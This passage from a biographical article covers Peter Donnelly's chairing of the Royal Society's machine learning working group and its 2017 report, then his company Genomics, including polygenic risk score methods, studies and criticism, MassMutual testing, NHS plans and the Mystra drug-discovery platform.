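| March 2018 | Podcast interview | Introduced by his Oxford posts |
| December 2018 | Royal Society panel | Listed by his Oxford posts |

He made all the remarks quoted below as chair, so they are better evidence of the group's position than of his own.

At the launch he said many people did not realise how often they used machine learning, and gave examples from their phones: voice recognition, Facebook's friend suggestions, mapping apps and Google search. He expected it to improve diagnosis and power driverless vehicles. He said the group wanted to "raise the level of public debate" and identify the technical challenges and the social, ethical and legal issues, which are the Core Group's second and third aims almost word for word.

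His fullest statement is a letter of 27 April 2016 to Nicola Blackwood MP, chair of the Commons Science and Technology Committee, which was holding an inquiry into robotics and AI. The month before, DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and Donnelly thought this had probably drawn attention to the field. In the letter, which the Royal Society (2016) put on its website, he distinguished human-level AI, which was "still some time from being developed", from systems built for specific tasks, which he said already affected society and would affect it much more over the next five to ten years.

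He then argued that the opportunities and risks were "application-specific", and that the right policy response was too. One of his examples, a driverless car, has to turn camera images into decisions about steering and braking, so the main worries are road safety and who pays after a crash. Another, a program that looks for disease in patients' records, raises questions about consent and clinical testing, so a single rule would fit neither case well. Donnelly gave no date for human-level AI and did not discuss its possible dangers.

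Donnelly offered to host a meeting between the committee and the working group, but Jennings gave evidence on the group's behalf on 24 May. The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records that Blackwood quoted Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". Jennings replied that general AI was "an extremely long way away", which is firmer than anything in Donnelly's letter. The letter's milder wording may reflect the group's membership, since Hassabis was trying to build such a system. Jennings was less confident about software that keeps learning after its release, and said scientists did not yet know how to check in general that such systems would behave safely. He also wanted to involve the public early, as Britain had done with embryo research and had failed to do with genetically modified crops.

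Others besides Donnelly spoke for the Society on AI. When the government replied to the committee's report in January 2017, the Royal Society (2017) issued a comment from Leyser and the lawyer Genevra Richardson, who co-chaired a separate project on data governance.

A week earlier, on 10 January according to the Royal Society's *Find out more*, Donnelly had joined a public panel chaired by the physicist Brian Cox. In its advertisement, *Brian Cox presents Science Matters* (2017), the Royal Society asked whether people should worry about AI taking over the world or whether there were "bigger and more imminent challenges". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a student newspaper account, Riach (2017) reports that the experts saw nothing close to the humanoid robots of science fiction. They admitted that they often had almost no information about how the most powerful systems reached their answers,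 but said that these systems were designed to do only the tasks people gave them. Riach does not say which of the five panellists held which view, so none of these views can be attributed to Donnelly.

### The 2017 report

The group published its report on 25 April 2017. The report kept to the 5–10 year horizon. On human-level AI, the group repeated the phrase "still some time" from Donnelly's letter and added that nobody could say when it would be possible. The report largely left out robotics and automated government decisions, but employment, which the Core Group had also set aside, had its own section. The group called for "careful stewardship" so that everyone would share the economic gains. It recommended a new framework for governing data, but advised against governance structures "for machine learning per se", for three reasons. Machine learning algorithms are computer programs, and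 it would be odd to regulate all uses of programming together. Most uses of machine learning, such as running a warehouse more efficiently, are uncontroversial. The difficult questions differ between sectors, so the existing regulators of transport, medicine and finance are better placed to answer them. A short passage on "security and control" deals mainly with hackers taking over connected devices, though in it the group also called for research into the unintended consequences of machine learning systems.

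These views date from 2016–17, when a typical system did one job and, according to the report, computers struggled to transfer what they had learned from one problem to another. A single general-purpose model can now write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions, so a fault in it can affect many sectors at once. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases many of its rules on how AI is used, much as the working group advised, but it also imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models, whatever sector their customers work in.

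When the report was published, Donnelly's comments stayed close to its contents. In a statement reproduced in the Centre for Human Genetics' *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society* (2017), he said that existing applications "only scratch the surface" of what the technology could do, and that much work was needed to share the benefits. IBTimes UK's *Will robots take over our jobs?* quotes him at the press conference on an "acute shortage" of trained people, whom some technology companies could pay far better than universities. He suggested that researchers might keep "one foot in academia and one in industry", as three members of his own group had recently begun to do.

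He also told the press that phones and other devices that collect personal data had "outgrown the existing framework". He said healthcare would need more regulation than a company reorganising its warehouse. He left some of the hardest questions to the public, including whether algorithms should be transparent.

At the launch event, according to UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, Donnelly said that machine learning differed from AI because it focused on specific tasks and could not match human judgement or grasp of context. The report describes machine learning as a branch of AI, so by "AI" he probably meant human-level AI. He said the technology was at "an early stage" and thought this was the time for society to decide how it should develop.

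### After the report

In October 2017 Donnelly gave an interview to Talking Machines, a podcast about machine learning. Audioboom's *The Pace of Change and The Public View of ML* (2017) says he spoke in his role with the working group, about its research on public attitudes. The polling company Ipsos MORI had done the research for the Society. Only 9 percent of people recognised the term "machine learning", but 89 percent had heard of at least one of its uses. When asked who should be held responsible for a machine's mistakes, 32 percent chose the organisation that ran it and 3 percent chose the machine.

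He returned to the podcast in March 2018, when Talking Machines' *Can an AI Practitioner Fix a Radio?* (2018) introduced him this time by his Oxford posts and his Fellowship. That December he joined another panel hosted by Brian Cox, with the neuroscientist Vivienne Ming and the computer scientist Suchi Saria, in the 2,000-seat hall of the Barbican in London. It was the last in a series of talks that the Society had set up partly because so few people in the survey knew what machine learning was. The Barbican's *You and AI* (2018) names DeepMind as the event's supporter. The Royal Society's announcement, *Brian Cox and Jim al-Khalili to host final You and AI events* (2018), still called Donnelly director of the Oxford centre, so he more likely left that post in 2018 than in 2017.

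It is less clear when he stopped being chair. The Society's profile of him lists the role twice, both times from November 2015, with one entry ending in December 2017 and the other in December 2025. The Society's archived page *About the machine learning project* calls the work that began in 2015 the "initial" project and says that the working group oversees a wider programme, so the group may have continued after its report. The Society used his Oxford titles in 2018, but this does not show whether he was still chair, because it had also used them for the January 2017 panel, when he certainly was. The podcast shows that he was still chair in October 2017. The 2025 date may only record when the Society formally closed the group, but nothing confirms this.

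Web searches turn up no statement by Donnelly on AI risk or safety since 2018. His recent public advocacy has instead been for the National Health Service to adopt polygenic risk scores, a campaign described in *The Genetics Revolution, Made Real*, a profile from the technology trade association techUK.

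## Genomics plc, from co-founder to chief executive

In 2014, almost two years before he took charge of the working group, Donnelly started Genomics with three other Oxford geneticists, Gil McVean, Chris Spencer and Gerton Lunter. McVean had worked with him on recombination hotspots. The company uses one large store of genetic data both to predict who is at risk of common diseases and to find targets for new drugs, usually proteins that a drug could act on.

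### Founding, leadership and money

Donnelly says he started the company out of frustration. On the company's *Our Team* page, he writes that advances in genetics "were not being translated to better healthcare for real people". In *Quantifying Disease Risk Using Genomics* (Donnelly, Agarwala and Richardson, 2022), an interview published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said that almost all his papers, talks and grant applications had promised that the research would affect patients, but "it just wasn't happening".

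The company was incorporated on 10 January 2014, according to Companies House, Britain's official register of companies. The register's *Company Overview for GENOMICS LIMITED* lists the name Genomics plc from 30 March 2015 to 7 November 2024. A filing shows that the company re-registered as a private limited company on that last date, changing "plc" to "Ltd". A public limited company may offer its shares to the public, but it doesn't have to list them on a stock exchange.

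Donnelly became chief executive in 2017. McVean later served as president until September 2024, when David Thornton, an executive from the health data company IQVIA, took over the internal running of the business. Genomics (2024) said Donnelly would keep responsibility for strategy and represent the company more in public. Genomics (2026) still quoted him as chief executive on 2 June 2026, and there is no sign of a change since.

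The company had about 85 staff during the pandemic, according to Erevena's *Interview with Professor Sir Peter Donnelly, Founder and CEO of Genomics*, and more than 150 in Britain and the United States, according to a more recent biography from Gene Forum. In August 2018 the company raised £25 million, as Sheridan (2018) reported in *Vertex leads Genomics' $32.5M B round, signs up for discovery collaboration*. Vertex, an American drug company, led the round and at the same time hired Genomics to look for drug targets.

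### How a polygenic risk score works

A polygenic risk score adds up the effects of many genetic variants:

S = Σ β<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the number of risk copies a person has of variant i (0, 1 or 2), and β<sub>i</sub> is the estimated effect of each copy, taken from genome-wide association studies. For a disease, β is usually the natural logarithm of the factor by which one copy multiplies the odds. In the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium's study, two copies of the chromosome 9 variant multiplied the odds of coronary artery disease by 1.9, so its β is half the logarithm of 1.9, or about 0.32. The table combines it with two invented variants for two imaginary people:

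| Variant | β | Ann's copies | Ann's βx | Ben's copies | Ben's βx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromosome 9 | 0.32 | 2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Second variant | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Third variant | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Score S | | | 0.74 | | 0.20 |

Ann and Ben each carry three risk copies, but hers raise risk more. Her score is 0.54 higher than his, so if they are alike in everything else, her odds are e<sup>0.54</sup>, or about 1.7, times his.

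Real scores use far more variants. Samani, Beeston and colleagues (2024) used a Genomics score with 2.8 million variants in *Polygenic risk score adds to a clinical risk score*. They rescaled it so that the average is about 0 and one unit is one standard deviation, the typical distance from the average.

A score on its own is not a risk. A 30-year-old with a high score is much less likely to have a heart attack in the next ten years than a 70-year-old with an average one. Genomics therefore combines the score with QRISK, the calculator that British GPs already use. QRISK turns age, sex, blood pressure, cholesterol, weight, smoking and family history into a percentage risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. In simplified form, the combination is

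new odds = QRISK odds × r<sup>S</sup>,

where r is the factor by which one standard deviation multiplies the odds. Suppose r is 1.5. Someone with a QRISK of 8 percent and a score one standard deviation above average moves up to 11.5 percent. Someone with a QRISK of 12 percent and a score one standard deviation below average moves down to 8.3 percent. English doctors treat 10 percent as high risk and consider statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, so these two patients would change places.

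### The heart disease studies

The company tried its combined tool in the HEART study, at twelve GP practices in north-east England and north Cumbria. Patients aged 45 to 64 came for a routine health check, and their doctors received both the QRISK figure and the combined one. Genomics paid for the study, and Donnelly is the last author of the published account, *A polygenic risk score added to a QRISK®2 cardiovascular disease risk calculator* (Fuat, Adlen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers mainly wanted to know whether the test was practical. Doctors and nurses agreed in 90.7 percent of their reports that it would fit easily into routine care.

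The combined figure was higher than QRISK for 388 of the 832 participants, and staff planned to change the care of 108 of those 388, or 28 percent. In its own announcement, Genomics (2022) described the same 108 people as 13.1 percent of all participants. It also said that 43 people had risen above the 10 percent threshold.

Aroon Hingorani of University College London, a prominent critic of polygenic risk scores, pointed out that others moved the opposite way. Hingorani (2025), in *Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores*, reanalysed the published data and found that about 5 percent of participants crossed the line upwards and 5 percent downwards, so the number eligible for statins stayed the same. Exchanging one group for the other would still prevent heart attacks if the people who moved up were in more danger than those who moved down. HEART cannot show whether they were, because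 every participant received both figures and there was no comparison group. BioNews' *Heart disease polygenic risk scores could be used by GPs* noted that it would take years of follow-up to learn whether testing saves lives.

Samani and colleagues, who included Donnelly and three others from Genomics, came closer to an answer. They recruited people at health checks in 147 English practices from 2012 and kept blood samples. They then compared 195 participants who later had a heart attack, a stroke or another major event with 396 similar participants who had not. QRISK had rated 61.5 percent of the 195 as high risk at their check. Adding those the combined tool rated as high risk raised this to 68.7 percent, or 14 more people. The gain was larger among those under 55, from 26 to 38 percent.

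Because the rule counts people flagged by either test, a second test can only add people, so even tossing a coin would have caught more of the future patients. Unlike a coin toss, the combined tool picked out future patients more often than other people. Their odds of moving up were 2.4 times as high as those of the comparison group, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.03 and 5.64. The score clearly carries information about heart disease, but this study measures its practical value only roughly.

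### Testing through a life insurer

In the United States, Genomics offers its tests through MassMutual, a large life insurer. MassMutual (2023) reported that, in a first group of more than 1,400 policyholders, one in five learned that they might be at higher risk of a preventable disease, and 71 percent planned to act on their results, for example by having a diagnostic test or changing their habits. Bannow (2024), in *MassMutual members can get gene tests*, an article for the health news outlet STAT, wrote that the 71 percent said they had changed their behaviour, but MassMutual reported only plans, which people may not have carried out. People who volunteer for such a test may also be more willing to act than others.

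In April 2024 MassMutual extended the offer to many of its 4.2 million policyholders, aged 35 to 70. They post a saliva sample and receive scores for eight conditions, among them type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and breast or prostate cancer. Donnelly told Bannow that people at high genetic risk had a particular reason to lower that risk in other ways, such as by attending screening or changing their diet.

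Robert Green, a medical geneticist at Harvard, thought looking for rare mutations with large effects would save more lives. These scores generally miss mutations in BRCA1 and BRCA2, which greatly raise the risk of breast cancer, so a woman with a low score could still carry one.

The other worry is privacy. MassMutual said that it would see only combined results, broken down by age, race and gender, and that scores would not affect "current premiums or policies". Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, asked whether the data might influence future rates. The company answered that the programme was for existing policyholders, which doesn't settle the question. In every US state except Florida, life insurers may use genetic results in an applicant's medical records. Members get a report to discuss with their doctor, so a result could enter their records and count against them if they later apply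 for a new policy.

### The case against the scores

Hingorani set out his main criticism in 2023 with ten co-authors, including Gratton, in *Performance of polygenic risk scores in screening, prediction, and risk stratification*. They converted the published results for 926 scores, covering 310 diseases, into a measure used for screening tests. This measure is the percentage of people who later fall ill who score above a cutoff, set so that 5 percent of those who stay healthy also score above it. The typical polygenic risk score identified 11 percent, compared with 5 percent for a worthless test and about 80 percent for a good one.

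For coronary artery disease the figure was 12 percent, which gives a likelihood ratio of 12 divided by 5, or 2.4. At age 50 the odds of developing the disease within ten years are about 1 to 19. By the theorem that Donnelly had explained to the jury in the Adams case, a positive result multiplies those odds by 2.4, raising them to about 1 to 8. Eight of every nine people who test positive will not get the disease in that time, and the test misses 88 percent of those who will. Most people have scores close to the average, so most future patients do too.

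McVean, then president of Genomics, replied in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on polygenic risk scores and their performance*. He said that the scores were not diagnostic tests and that nobody had judged QRISK in this way. He said the scores were meant to be used, preferably together with other risk factors, to decide who should start screening or statins earlier. Hingorani and colleagues agree that established risk factors such as blood pressure and cholesterol also predict heart disease poorly on their own, but they see no merit in matching one poor predictor with another.

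In his reply, McVean doesn't address their other calculation, which does combine the score with QRISK. They used data Genomics researchers had published on UK Biobank volunteers. With a 10 percent threshold, QRISK detected 81 percent of future patients and wrongly flagged 42 percent of the others. Adding the score changed these figures to 84 and 41 percent. If statins prevent a fifth of heart attacks and strokes, the improvement would prevent 21 more, one for every 8,879 people tested.

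Whether that is worth doing depends largely on cost. Mark Iles, an epidemiologist at Leeds, told the Science Media Centre that 21 extra events was a gain of 3 percent, which sounded reasonable to him. James Ware of Imperial College London said doctors could prevent as many by lowering the threshold for statins, but that a score would be nearly free for anyone whose DNA had already been analysed. One DNA sample also gives scores for many diseases, and Genomics had more than 45 scores by 2022, so it is unfair to attribute the whole cost of testing to heart disease.

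The company has more difficulty answering the comparison with simpler rules. Donnelly argued in 2022 that women with the highest breast cancer scores should have mammograms sooner, because by their early forties they have the same risk as a typical woman in her early to mid-fifties. Hingorani cites a British modelling study of this idea, which estimated that testing all women in their forties and screening the fifth with the highest scores would avert 102 deaths. Lowering the starting age for everyone from 50 to 48 would avert about as many, without any genetic tests. Michael Inouye and Sam Lambert, who lead the catalogue of scores that Hingorani and colleagues analysed, objected that the 2023 study took a narrow view. They said that programmes which also vary how often people are screened do show benefits.

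Both sides have commercial ties. McVean co-founded Genomics plc, and Nicholas Wald, senior author of the 2023 study, is a director of Polypill, a company that sells a rival approach to preventing heart disease.

#### Ancestry

Most people in the original genetic studies had European ancestry, and scores usually predict less well in other groups. This is partly because many variants in a score are only markers for nearby variants that weren't tested, and the correlations between nearby variants vary by population.

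Donnelly acknowledged the problem in the 2022 interview and called for more diverse studies and better methods. He said his company's breast cancer score for women of East Asian origin was more powerful than the best published score for European women. If he is right, this is evidence of progress, but showing that the gap has closed would require a comparison with the company's own score for European women, which he also described as better than the published one.

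HEART provides almost no evidence on this point, since 97.5 percent of its participants were White. Samani and colleagues found that the score separated future patients from others about equally well in White participants and in non-White participants, most of whom were of South Asian origin. That is encouraging, but only 44 of the 195 patients were not White.

### Has the NHS committed to a rollout?

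In the summary of his Gene Forum talk, Donnelly says the NHS has committed to rolling out polygenic risk scores nationwide within a decade. techUK gives the date as 2035 and credits his campaign for the decision. Both sources refer to *Fit for the Future*, the government's 10 Year Health Plan for England.

The claim has some basis. Hingorani, who opposes the policy, quotes the plan's aim to "implement universal newborn genomic testing and population based polygenic risk scoring". The first practical step is much smaller. According to PHG Foundation's *Personalised health*, a summary by a health policy group, the NHS will test combined risk scores for heart disease in a trial with Our Future Health, a large British research programme, with "potential" to extend them to other diseases. BioNews' *NHS ten year plan includes ambition to offer genome sequencing* also describes this work as exploring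 possible uses. Genomics itself was more careful than its chief executive when it welcomed the plan, writing that the plan "suggests" such a trial.

Population-wide scoring is an official aim for England, but "committed to rolling out" overstates how settled it is. Genomics also has a direct interest, because it is the only supplier of genetic results to Our Future Health.

### Drug discovery and Mystra

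The other half of the business starts from the fact that most experimental drugs fail. If people who inherit a less active version of some protein have fewer heart attacks, a drug that blocks the protein may prevent heart attacks too. Genetic data can therefore provide some of the evidence a trial would, before the drug is tested.

Donnelly and his company often say that drug targets with genetic support are 2.6 times as likely to succeed. The figure comes from *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024), which compared drug programmes with and without such support, from the start of clinical trials to approval. If an unsupported programme had an 8 percent chance of approval, a supported one would have about 21 percent, so most would still fail. The advantage differs between areas of medicine and is larger when researchers are more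 confident about which gene is responsible. Association studies often leave this uncertain.

The figure of 2.6 accurately describes past programmes, but it may not predict how much a company gains by choosing targets using genetic evidence. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics*, a review, made this point about earlier estimates that the advantage was about double. Those estimates came from looking back at drugs that companies had not necessarily chosen for genetic reasons. The reviewers added that newer methods might do better than the estimates implied. The 2.6 figure also measures the value of genetic evidence from any source, not the performance of Genomics' software.

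Genomics also says that 95 percent of drug candidates fail in trials. Minikel and colleagues put the approval rate at about 10 percent, and Donnelly himself gave a failure rate of 90 percent in his interview with Erevena.

Vertex has been the company's longest-standing known partner. Under the 2018 agreement, it pays for Genomics' work and owes further payments and royalties if new targets lead to drugs, according to Labmate Online's *Collaboration to Advance Developments in Transformative Medicines*. Donnelly said at the time that the next generation of data and algorithms "promises to be transformative". The partners extended the agreement in 2021 and again in 2024, when Genomics (2024) described the work as using human genetics and machine learning. Genomics (2026) announced a further extension on 18 November 2026. Vertex evidently thinks the analysis is worth paying for, though it is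 also an investor in Genomics.

In October 2025 the company began selling access to its own research tools under the name Mystra. Genomics (2025) described Mystra as a platform for statistical geneticists that holds the results of more than 20,000 genome-wide association studies, converted to a common format so that users can compare them. Customers can use it themselves, add their own data, or pay Genomics' scientists to do the analysis.

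Mystra AI followed in June 2026, with more than 45,000 studies. It is for scientists without training in statistical genetics and for staff who decide which drugs a company should buy or license. They type a question in ordinary language, such as whether a drug already on the market might treat a second disease. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks using other software, then use Mystra's data and analysis tools to produce an answer with charts and supporting evidence. The company says users can trace how the agents reached each conclusion. This would be a useful safeguard, because a poor choice of study or a marker mistaken for a cause can be hard to spot in a fluent answer.

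Donnelly said the agents "have been successfully proven in both pharmaceutical and biotech contexts". Genomics published neither error rates nor a comparison with human geneticists at the launch, so this rests on the company's word. So do its claims to have the world's largest database of this kind, to have identified more than 100 drug targets, and to turn months of analysis into minutes. Two customers gave some outside support for the claim that drug companies use the product, though both were quoted in the company's own press release. A geneticist at BridgeBio Pharma said it was speeding up her team's daily work, and the head of Relation Therapeutics said his researchers could explore biological questions faster.
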